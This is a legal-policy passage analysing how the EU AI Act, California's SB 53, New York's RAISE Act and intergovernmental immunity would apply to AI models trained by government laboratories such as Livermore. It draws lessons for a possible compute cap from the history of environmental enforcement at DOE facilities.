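Sharing a model under a research-only license would support a laboratory's claim that the model has a purely scientific purpose. But if that claim failed, the restriction would disqualify the laboratory from the Act's lighter rules for open-source models, which require a license that allows commercial use. This matters only for models without systemic risk, since models with systemic risk do not get the lighter rules anyway.

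### One model at three stages

A national supercomputing center with a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need about two months at 40 percent utilization to train a language model using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At first, the center's scientists use the model only for internal research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and Article 2 excludes the research itself. The center therefore has no duty to notify the Commission, even though training the model took twice the threshold compute. The Commission expects notification once a developer knows that a model meant for the market will pass the threshold. That would apply to the center if it planned from the start to publish the model, so a public institute could avoid early notification by leaving the model's purpose undecided.

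The center then posts the model online for anyone to download. Assuming this counts as commercial activity, the center becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties. It must notify the Commission, and the safest course would be to do so within two weeks of deciding to release the model. It must also:

- write technical documentation and give developers the information they need to build on the model
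- adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data
- test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

An open-source license would normally remove the documentation duties, but not for a model with systemic risk.

Finally, the center lends the model to the defense ministry. The Act does not cover the ministry's use if it is exclusively for defense, but the center keeps all its duties for the public version. The ministry's engineers could retrain the model with more than 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the original compute, without taking on a provider's duties, as long as the retrained model stayed within the ministry.

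If the center did the retraining instead, the Commission would normally treat the result as a later stage of the same model. Read literally, the rules might then require the center to document a classified version. The protection for national security should prevent this, but the center would be safer keeping the two versions and their records separate.

Incidents could be harder to separate. If the ministry found a dangerous flaw in its secret version, the public version might well have it too. The center would have to address the risk in the public model, but secrecy rules could stop it from telling the Commission how it had learned of the flaw.

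If the center had trained the model for the ministry and never released it, the Commission would probably never have heard of it. A compute cap written like the AI Act would have the same limitation, because it would apply to a state's published models but not its secret ones.

### Changes to the Act in 2025 and 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Providers of models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by requesting information, evaluating models, ordering recalls, and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a public institute with little or no commercial revenue, the maximum fine would be €15 million.

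In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left the provider definition, the exclusions for defense and research, and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which now apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A state institute must therefore comply with the rules for its language model well before a police force must comply with the high-risk rules for a system built on that model.

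The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If an investigation of such a system requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, a national regulator must assist the AI Office.

### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States signed it that September. Countries that join must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, which would include a company such as UT-Battelle when it does DOE's work.

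The Council of Europe's AI convention gives governments more room on security than the AI Act does. It excludes national defense. Countries also need not apply it to activities "related to" protecting their national security interests, a looser test than the AI Act's "exclusively", though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no compute threshold, so joining it would not require a government to report training runs of any size.

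## State frontier AI laws and federal immunity

California and New York have laws that apply to a developer once it trains a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore in California, could reach the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half months. But the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government, and the Supreme Court has said this protection covers federally owned nuclear plants run by private companies. California therefore probably could not enforce its law at Livermore. It would have a better case against a company that trained the same model for the government on its own machines.

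### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks, so a model that only predicts how plutonium ages would not qualify at any size. A laboratory that lightly fine-tuned someone else's model probably would not become a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much compute the laboratory itself has used or intends to use.

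A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty could apply to a model that nobody outside a laboratory uses. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report when they deploy a model and report serious safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

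New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but adds a filing requirement. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office and pay a share of that office's costs.

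| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million, including affiliates | More than $500 million, including affiliates |
| Definition of "person" | None | Individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization" |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts accredited New York institutions doing academic AI research |
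| State computing programs | No exemption | Exempts the Empire AI consortium |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's definition of a person excludes government agencies, because the word "other" in its list implies that everything listed is nongovernmental. But the list includes limited liability companies, and Brookhaven Science Associates, which operates DOE's Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, is one. The company would therefore be a person under the RAISE Act even though DOE would not.

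California's SB 53 does not say whether its rules for developers apply to public bodies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the California law has no equivalent of New York's academic exemption. SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be part of the University of California, but does not exempt the cluster from the rules for developers.

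### The two rules of intergovernmental immunity

Intergovernmental immunity comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax on the Bank of the United States. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that states have no power to "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the operation of valid federal laws.

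The Court later applied this principle to licenses and inspections. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it overturned the conviction of a Post Office employee who had driven a mail truck without a Maryland license, because the state could not add to the qualifications the federal government had set for its driver. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that some general rules, such as how to turn at a street corner, might still apply to federal employees. In *Mayo v. United States* (1943), Florida officials had stopped the distribution of federal fertilizer to farmers because the bags lacked stamps showing payment of a state inspection fee. The Court held that Florida could not impose the fee without Congress's consent. New York's filing requirement and share of costs would look rather similar to these state requirements if the state applied them to a federal agency.

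For many years, the doctrine also blocked state laws that merely raised the government's costs, including through its contractors. The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed it to two rules, which it restated in *United States v. Washington* (2022). A state may not regulate the United States directly, and it may not discriminate against the United States or those it deals with. The doctrine no longer blocks a neutral law just because it makes a contractor's services more expensive.

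*North Dakota v. United States* (1990) shows how far a state can go under the narrower doctrine. To keep untaxed liquor out of its ordinary market, North Dakota required out-of-state suppliers to report their liquor shipments to military bases and to label each bottle for use only there. Some suppliers refused to ship to the bases or raised their prices. The Court upheld both requirements 5–4, without a majority opinion. Four justices reasoned that the rules regulated suppliers rather than the military, and that the state's liquor system as a whole did not treat the military worse than other buyers.

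Washington State broke the rule against discrimination. Its 2018 law made it easier to get workers' compensation for illnesses linked to the cleanup of Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, but covered only people working there for the United States, in practice the employees of federal contractors. The federal government, which paid the claims, said that between $17 million and $37 million was at stake. The Court unanimously struck down the law because state and private employers did not bear the same costs. By then, Washington had already replaced it with a law covering workers at any radiological hazardous waste facility.

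Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act singles out federal contractors, but New York could face an immunity challenge because it exempts its own Empire AI consortium and not Brookhaven's operator. In *Dawson v. Steager* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia tax break for some retired state law enforcement officers because the state had denied it to a retired federal marshal who had done a similar job. Brookhaven's operator could argue that it does similar work to Empire AI. New York would probably reply that it treats the operator like any private developer, but West Virginia also denied its tax break to many other people and still lost.

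### *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) is the closest precedent for a contractor-operated laboratory. The Goodyear Atomic Corporation ran the federally owned Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Ohio under a contract with DOE. The plant was the only one producing nuclear fuel for the Navy. In July 1980 Esto Miller, a maintenance mechanic, fell from a scaffold and broke an ankle, apparently because a glove had caught on a protruding bolt.

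Miller received about $9,000 in workers' compensation and then applied for more. Ohio's safety code prohibited projecting parts on scaffolds, and the state constitution entitled workers to an extra 15 to 50 percent if their employer had broken a specific safety rule. The state recovered the extra payments by raising the employer's insurance premiums. Ohio's Industrial Commission rejected the claim, reasoning that federal law preempted the safety code at Portsmouth. The Ohio Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that federal nuclear law did not displace state safety requirements unrelated to radiation.

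The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for Miller, 6–2, but for a different reason. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Ohio court had overlooked the difference between regulating a private facility and regulating a federal one. Relying on *Hancock v. Train*, a 1976 case about state pollution permits at federal sites, the majority held that a federally owned plant doing the government's work is immune from direct state control, even if a private company runs it, unless Congress clearly authorizes that control. The majority saw no important difference between requiring a permit and ordering a facility to follow state rules, because in both cases the state claims the power to dictate how the federal work is done.

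Congress had given such authorization for workers' compensation in a 1936 statute, which allowed states to apply their compensation laws to federal property to the same extent as elsewhere. When Congress passed it, at least 15 states already had extra remedies for employer misconduct, and eight of them, including Ohio, increased awards when an employer broke a safety rule. The Court assumed that Congress knew this. It also noted that Goodyear could ignore the safety code and pay the additional award, which made the award less intrusive than a direct order. Because Congress had authorized the award, the Court did not have to decide whether it counted as direct regulation.

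Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought it clearly did. White described the award as a penalty that would push the plant to obey more than 200 pages of detailed state rules, and he doubted that Congress had meant to allow this. But he agreed with the majority that the plant counted as a federal instrumentality even though a private company operated it.

The rule under which Miller won is a serious obstacle for a state that wants to regulate a national laboratory. Congress has passed no comparable statute letting states apply AI laws to federal facilities.

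### A large model on El Capitan

Suppose Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, the company that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses El Capitan to train a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The run takes about three months at 35 percent utilization. NNSA ordered the model for weapons research and keeps it secret.

The company fits SB 53's definition of a frontier developer fairly easily, because a limited liability company is a person in ordinary legal usage and this one trained the model. One could also say that NNSA "initiated the training", but the phrase more naturally describes whoever starts the run.

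The revenue test is harder to apply because SB 53 does not define gross revenue. Running Livermore costs several times the $500 million threshold each year, and DOE pays nearly all of it. If those payments counted as the operator's gross revenue, the operator would be a large developer. But it could argue that it spends government money on the government's behalf and earns only a management fee.

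The operator might meet SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold through its affiliates. Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT and Amentum each have annual revenue well above that amount, so the operator would qualify if any of them legally controlled it. However, its members share control, and SB 53 does not specify whether shared control is enough.

If the operator is a large developer, California's requirements are a poor fit for the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists expert help in creating nuclear weapons first, which is also what NNSA wants the model to provide. The law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which should cover the weapons work but would not cover every accident. Theft of the model's weights would still be a reportable incident if it led to a death or injury.

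SB 53 also conflicts with federal secrecy rules. The operator could remove national security information from its published framework, but it would have to describe what it had removed as far as security allowed. Under SB 53, developers may not stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, but federal law restricts who may receive nuclear weapons information. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so DOE could avoid many of the law's requirements by writing incompatible secrecy terms into the operating contract.

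Immunity would probably protect the operator from the remaining requirements. Livermore is federally owned and does federal work, as Portsmouth did. The Court's rule in *Goodyear Atomic* covers any federally owned facility performing a federal function, although the opinion described nuclear production plants and Livermore designs weapons instead of producing nuclear fuel. If California could penalize the operator for departing from its safety framework, the state would be supervising how a federal laboratory does its work.

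California's best argument is that SB 53 mostly requires paperwork, and the Supreme Court upheld a reporting requirement in *North Dakota*. But the liquor suppliers in that case were private businesses reporting on their own goods, whereas Livermore's operator would be reporting on research inside a federal laboratory. In *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers California struck down special state cleanup standards for a former nuclear research site where Boeing was working for DOE. It held that the state was regulating the department's cleanup directly. That decision would help Livermore's operator, although the comparison is imperfect because SB 53 is less demanding and applies to everyone above its threshold.

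The state could also argue that the operator is legally separate from the government. In *United States v. New Mexico*, the Supreme Court allowed states to tax DOE contractors partly on that ground. Six years later, in *Goodyear Atomic*, the Court said that federal facilities are shielded from direct state regulation even when private contractors run them. A contractor can therefore owe state tax while its work at a federal facility remains immune from direct regulation. DOE's operating contracts generally require contractors to follow applicable state laws, but such a clause does not make a law applicable or replace the authorization the Court requires from Congress.

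Federal land could provide a separate defense. The United States has exclusive jurisdiction over some federal land, known as federal enclaves, where state laws passed after the transfer generally do not apply without Congress's permission. Federal ownership alone does not create an enclave, and since 1940 the government has had to formally accept jurisdiction over newly acquired land. Whether El Capitan is on an enclave would depend on how the government acquired the land. The operator would not need to win this argument, because the Portsmouth plant was not on an enclave.

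### The same model at Berkeley or in a commercial cloud

If researchers trained the model at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the developer would probably be the University of California. Its revenue is far above $500 million, but it might not be a "person" under SB 53. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that "person" in the state's False Claims Act covers charter schools and their operators but not public school districts. The university could compare itself to the districts because it is part of the state. California could reply that the Regents are legally a corporation and that SB 53, unlike New York's law, exempts no universities.

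DOE owns the laboratory's research facilities, but the university owns most of the land beneath them, so an enclave defense would be weak. *Goodyear Atomic* would still protect a DOE project on DOE's machine, but it would not protect a university professor who trained the same model on a campus cluster without any federal role. In that case, the Regents would have to rely on the definition of a person.

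New York would have more trouble applying its law to the university. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, though that could include a Berkeley model that New Yorkers download. The Act's academic exemption would not protect the university, because it applies only to institutions in New York State. But the Regents could argue that a state university is not a nongovernmental organization, so the Act does not apply to it.

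Suppose a federal agency hires a cloud company to train a model in the company's own data center in California. The company is a legal person, almost certainly passes the revenue test and owns the machine. Because the facility is not federally owned, the main rule in *Goodyear Atomic* does not directly apply. SB 53 also covers the company on the same terms as any other developer, so the state would not be discriminating. The requirements might raise the price the agency pays, but the Court no longer treats higher costs alone as a violation of federal immunity.

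The company could still object to specific requirements. If the contract made the model's existence secret, SB 53's exception for federal contracts would excuse the company from disclosing it. A court might also find that the state was interfering with the agency's work, even on private property. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the same federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention because the ban would have let the state override a federal decision to use contractors. A requirement to publish a safety framework leaves the agency much more freedom than a ban, so I expect this argument to fail against most of SB 53.

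If the company instead only rents out the machine and federal employees do the training, the agency would be the developer. Immunity would then protect it even if a court read "person" to include the federal government.

### Federal preemption and the campaign against state AI laws

Preemption and immunity both come from the Supremacy Clause. A state can regulate a private company unless federal law preempts the state's rules, but immunity bars it from directly regulating a federal facility unless Congress clearly allows it. Preemption would therefore matter most to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, while a federal laboratory could rely on immunity even if Congress never passed an AI law.

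The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws in general. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge them. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order named only one state law, Colorado's SB24-205 on discrimination by AI systems. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to override one.

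xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the Colorado law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

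*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the original law by July, though a new federal proposal still singled it out. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that in August the Justice Department also supported xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a lawsuit. The Colorado and Minnesota laws regulate how people use AI and have no compute threshold, so victories against them would not necessarily threaten SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose and manage risks.

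Congress could do more with a statute, but as of late 2026 it has not passed one that generally preempts state AI laws. The main bipartisan proposal in the House is the Obernolte–Trahan draft from June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

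That wording would probably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly.

### What immunity would block without preemption

If the campaign for preemption fails, California and New York can keep regulating private developers, including many that sell to the government. They still could not directly regulate DOE's own training or, most likely, its contractors' work at federal laboratories. New York, for example, could not make a federal agency file a disclosure statement before training a model. A state compute cap or licensing rule would face an even stronger objection than SB 53 does, because it would let the state decide whether the federal work could happen.

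Immunity would protect a laboratory's machines less when private companies used them for their own purposes. If a company rented time on a DOE supercomputer in California to train a commercial chatbot, it could not easily claim to be performing a federal function. The state could try to apply SB 53 to the company as the developer, but it could not order DOE to open the machine for inspection.

States could also learn about federal computing from suppliers. Under *North Dakota*, California could require everyone who sells large AI clusters in the state to report their deliveries, including those to Livermore. The rule would have to treat federal and private buyers alike, and federal secrecy law could still preempt it for classified equipment. The state might learn from the reports how many chips a laboratory had bought, but not whether anyone had used them to train a model.

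## How environmental law came to bind federal facilities

Congress can let outside regulators oversee federal sites, and it has done so most thoroughly for pollution. State inspectors can enter a nuclear weapons laboratory to check how it stores hazardous waste, and the state can fine DOE for violations. Establishing those powers took more than two decades because courts kept interpreting unclear wording in the federal government's favor. A compute cap meant to cover DOE would need wording clear enough to hold up in the same courts.

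### The 1976 permit rulings

In 1959, Congress first asked federal agencies to help control air pollution, but left cooperation largely voluntary. By 1970, a Senate committee was calling the agencies "notoriously laggard". That year Congress added section 118 to the Clean Air Act, which required federal facilities to comply with federal, state and local "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution" to the same extent as anyone else.

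Kentucky thought this included its permit rule, which barred anyone from operating a source of air pollution without the state's permission. It asked for applications from several Army bases, two power plants owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, and the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where Union Carbide enriched uranium for the Atomic Energy Commission. All of them declined to apply, but they supplied or offered the information Kentucky wanted. The Tennessee Valley Authority filled in the state's forms while denying that it had to.

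Kentucky sued and lost 7–2 in the Supreme Court in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Everyone agreed that section 118 of the Clean Air Act bound federal facilities to the state's emission limits and deadlines. But the Court held that states can regulate federal activities only where Congress has given "clear and unambiguous" permission, and that the word "requirements" in section 118 did not clearly include permits. Kentucky objected that a limit it could not enforce was meaningless. The Court replied that states were not the only ones who could enforce the limits.

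On the same day, the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to state water pollution permits in *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976).

A compute law could easily have the same gap. If Congress only told DOE to comply with a cap, DOE would have to keep its training runs below the limit, but it could still argue that Congress had not clearly required it to apply for licenses, file reports or admit inspectors.

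### How Congress rewrote the laws

Congress responded within months. In October 1976, it passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste. Section 6001 (42 USC 6961) subjects federal facilities to all requirements, "both substantive and procedural", including those for permits and reporting.

Congress then rewrote section 118 in the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977*. Federal facilities now had to comply with "all Federal, State, interstate, and local requirements, administrative authority, and process and sanctions". The new text expressly covered recordkeeping, reports and permits, and applied regardless of any immunity the agencies had. "Administrative authority" meant that a state regulator could issue orders without first going to court.

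In December 1977, Congress made nearly the same changes to section 313 of the Clean Water Act, but it limited the civil penalties that the federal government could owe. The government had to pay only penalties "arising under Federal law" and those that state or local judges used to make it obey their orders.

DOE continued to resist, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act kept its weapons plants outside RCRA. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument and held that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge had to get a hazardous waste permit or seek an exemption from the president.

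### Fines at the Fernald uranium plant

By the 1980s, the main dispute was about fines. In 1986, Ohio sued DOE for breaking water pollution and hazardous waste laws at Fernald, a uranium processing plant that lacked a required RCRA permit. The two sides settled nearly everything except whether DOE owed civil penalties. Ohio wanted $250,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio*.

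In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not waived the government's immunity from punitive fines, which punish past violations. DOE accepted that it could face coercive fines, which pressure a party to obey a court order and stop once it complies.

The 1977 wording seemed to help Ohio. "Sanctions" can include punishments, and the clause about penalties "arising under Federal law" would have had little purpose if it covered only coercive fines. Justice David Souter admitted that the Court could not satisfactorily explain the clause and suggested that somebody might have been careless. But courts read waivers of immunity narrowly, so the uncertainty worked against Ohio.

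Ohio also argued that federal agencies would not comply unless they risked punishment. The Court thought this too pessimistic, because coercive fines can become just as expensive as punitive ones once they start. That answer is reasonable for a plant that leaks for years but weak for a compute cap, since El Capitan could perform a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight days. Training would probably be over before a court issued an order to enforce.

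### The Federal Facility Compliance Act

Less than six months after the Fernald decision, Congress passed the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. The act amended RCRA to cover all civil and administrative penalties "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". It also expressly waived the government's immunity and added federal agencies to RCRA's definition of a person.

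Congress did not make the same change to the air and water laws, which still have their 1977 wording. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Clean Air Act (CAA) and Federal Facilities*, a state's power to fine federal facilities for air pollution depends partly on which federal appeals court covers the state. The court that covers Tennessee has allowed such fines, and the one that covers Florida has rejected them.

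| Law | Section on federal facilities | Must federal sites get state permits? | Can states fine them for past violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | 118 | Yes, since 1977 | Depends on the appeals court |
| Clean Water Act | 313 | Yes, since 1977 | No |
| RCRA (hazardous waste) | 6001 | Yes, since 1976 | Yes, since 1992 |

The 1992 act also strengthened federal enforcement. The EPA must inspect federal hazardous waste facilities every year, at the expense of the agency that owns or operates them, and states with approved programs may inspect them too. The EPA can issue orders to a federal agency as it would to a private company, but the agency must have a chance to confer with the EPA's administrator before an order becomes final. Federal employees do not personally owe civil fines for their official acts, but they, unlike their agencies, can face criminal charges.

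Mixed waste, which contains both hazardous chemicals and radioactive material, was a particular problem for DOE. RCRA restricts how long anyone may store untreated hazardous waste, and DOE did not have enough treatment plants for its mixed waste. If the new fines had applied immediately, the department could have been fined for every day it kept waste that it had no lawful way to treat.

Congress therefore delayed those fines for three years and made DOE account for the waste in the meantime. Within 180 days, DOE had to send the EPA and the governors of affected states a national inventory. The inventory had to list how much mixed waste each site held, where it came from, how much more DOE expected to produce over the next five years, and what treatment was available.

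DOE then had to write a treatment plan for each site unless it already had a suitable agreement, permit or order. State regulators, or the EPA where a state lacked authority, could approve, change or reject the plan. Once they approved it, they had to issue an order making it binding. After the three years, DOE would still avoid fines for storing mixed waste as long as it obeyed the plan and the order.

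A compute law could follow the same sequence. Before a cap took effect, DOE might have to give a regulator a list of its AI-capable clusters and its recent and planned large training runs. The regulator would then know roughly how much work the cap would stop, and DOE would have time to redesign projects or ask for exceptions.

States have enforced environmental law against federal weapons laboratories. In February 2014, a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed burst in an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. That December, the state announced fines of more than $54 million against DOE for hazardous waste violations at the laboratory and the repository. DOE later settled by agreeing to fund more than $70 million in roads, water systems and other projects in the state.

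### Evidence that compliance improved

Federal agencies' compliance improved after the 1992 act. *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage*, a page on FedCenter, the government's environmental compliance website, gives the EPA's figures for significant noncompliance, the most serious category of hazardous waste violation. In 1993, 44 percent of inspected federal facilities had no such violations. The share rose to 88 percent by 1998 and was about 90 percent when FedCenter updated the page in December 2018.

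FedCenter credits the act for the improvement, and the timing fits. But the EPA started measuring compliance in 1993, after the act had passed, so there are no earlier figures to show whether compliance was already improving. The figures also cover only inspected facilities, and regulators may have chosen different ones from year to year. Even if the act caused most of the change, annual inspections may have contributed as much as the threat of fines.

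Some evidence suggests that the earlier, weaker duties were not enough. In 1975, ACUS, a federal agency that studies how the government operates, found that federal facilities were still breaking pollution rules. The Clean Air Act had required them to comply since 1970, but it did not clearly let states enforce that requirement.

### Presidential exemptions and Groom Lake

Each of these laws lets the president exempt a federal facility from a requirement when doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Congress tried to limit this power in the 1970 version of section 118, whose exemption provision the Supreme Court reproduced in *Hancock*. An exemption could last no more than a year, though the president could renew it after making a new finding. The president had to report all exemptions to Congress each January and give reasons. A shortage of money justified an exemption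 only if the president had asked Congress for the funds and Congress had refused.

In 1977, Congress added broader exemptions for military equipment to the air and water laws. The president can exempt whole categories of weapons, aircraft or other property that are "uniquely military in nature", and must reconsider the need for each exemption every three years. A supercomputer that runs weapons simulations might not qualify under a similar rule, because civilian scientists use nearly identical machines.

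The best-known exemption concerns a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. In 1994, former workers and a worker's widow sued the Air Force under RCRA, alleging that it had handled hazardous waste illegally. They also sued the EPA for failing to inspect the site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided both cases in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

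The workers' suit against the EPA had already led the agency to inspect the site between December 1994 and March 1995. The agency shared its classified report with Nevada officials who had suitable clearances. The Air Force also compiled an inventory of its waste and signed an agreement with the EPA about future compliance.

RCRA requires the EPA to publish such reports, and the trial judge held that the law had no exception for classified information. President Clinton then issued *Presidential Determination No. 95-45* (1995), printed in the Federal Register, which exempted the site only from rules that would make it disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The site still had to follow the rules on handling waste. The Ninth Circuit upheld the exemption and said Congress had left it to the president to judge the country's paramount interest.

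The workers' case against the Air Force failed completely. The Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold military secrets from a lawsuit. The court accepted that even harmless-looking facts could reveal something important when combined. It upheld the dismissal because the workers could not prove their claims without secret evidence and because the subject of the case was secret.

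A regulator can therefore inspect a very secret site without publishing what it finds. But the inspection took place only after a lawsuit, and the plaintiffs never saw the results.

The one-year limit is also less strict than it looks, because presidents can issue an exemption again. In a report to Congress, the White House (1998) explained that secrecy remained in the paramount interest of the country. Five years later, President Bush issued the exemption again in *Presidential Determination No. 2003–39* (Federal Register, 2003). Presidents can also use the power more broadly than Clinton did. In 1980, President Carter exempted Fort Allen in Puerto Rico from RCRA and other environmental laws altogether so that the government could house refugees there.

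### When one federal agency fines another

The EPA and DOE both belong to the executive branch, so a lawsuit between them, unlike a state's lawsuit against DOE, looks rather like the government suing itself. This raises two constitutional problems. Federal courts can decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and the president has authority to supervise departments and settle their disagreements.

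The Justice Department addressed these problems in a series of legal opinions. The Justice Department (1989) concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian uses of nuclear material, could fine the Air Force as long as the executive branch resolved any dispute internally. In 1994, it decided that the housing department could not bring enforcement proceedings against other agencies under the Fair Housing Act, because Congress had not expressly given it that power.

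The Justice Department's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) settled a similar dispute between the EPA and the Pentagon over the Clean Air Act. The act let the EPA penalize any "person" who violated it, and since 1977 its definition of "person" had included federal agencies. The Pentagon argued that a general definition was not clear enough to authorize penalties against agencies. The Justice Department sided with the EPA, partly because a 1977 House report had stated outright that the new definition was meant to allow sanctions against federal violators.

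Under the opinion, the EPA could not take the Pentagon to court. An agency can contest a penalty at a hearing, consult the EPA's administrator and appeal to the president. If it still refuses to pay, the EPA can ask the attorney general to sue, but the attorney general would decline because courts generally cannot decide such suits. The Justice Department reached a similar conclusion in 2000 about fines under RCRA for leaking underground tanks.

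A federal AI regulator would have much the same power over DOE as EPA has. It could issue an order and a fine, and DOE would have to respond formally, but the president could overrule the regulator. States and private citizens are more independent because the president does not control whether they sue. Congress would have to decide whether California, for example, could enforce a federal cap at Livermore.

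### Nuclear safety and the advisory alternative

DOE mostly regulates its own nuclear safety. In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave the licensing of commercial reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the weapons and research sites to an agency that soon became part of DOE. With a few exceptions, DOE's nuclear facilities do not need NRC licenses. DOE writes the safety rules, inspects the facilities and can fine many of the contractors that run them.

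Both systems can apply to a single drum of mixed waste. RCRA lets a state regulate the hazardous chemicals in the drum, while DOE remains responsible for the safety of the radioactive material.

In 1988, after serious safety problems at aging weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board, an independent federal agency, reviews safety at DOE's defense nuclear sites and makes public recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must accept or reject each one and explain any rejection, and Congress receives reports on the outcome. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public safety, it also writes to the president. The board cannot fine DOE, issue a license or close a plant.

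The board depends heavily on access to information. In 2018, DOE issued an order that restricted the board's contact with staff and contractors and its access to some documents. Congress responded by strengthening the board's right to enter facilities and see information. An advisory body for government AI would need similar rights from the start, because its advice would be of little use if laboratories could choose which training runs to show it.

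DOE considered giving up some of its authority over nuclear safety after an advisory committee recommended outside regulation in 1995. The department ran trials with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a few sites, including Lawrence Berkeley, but abandoned the idea in 1999.

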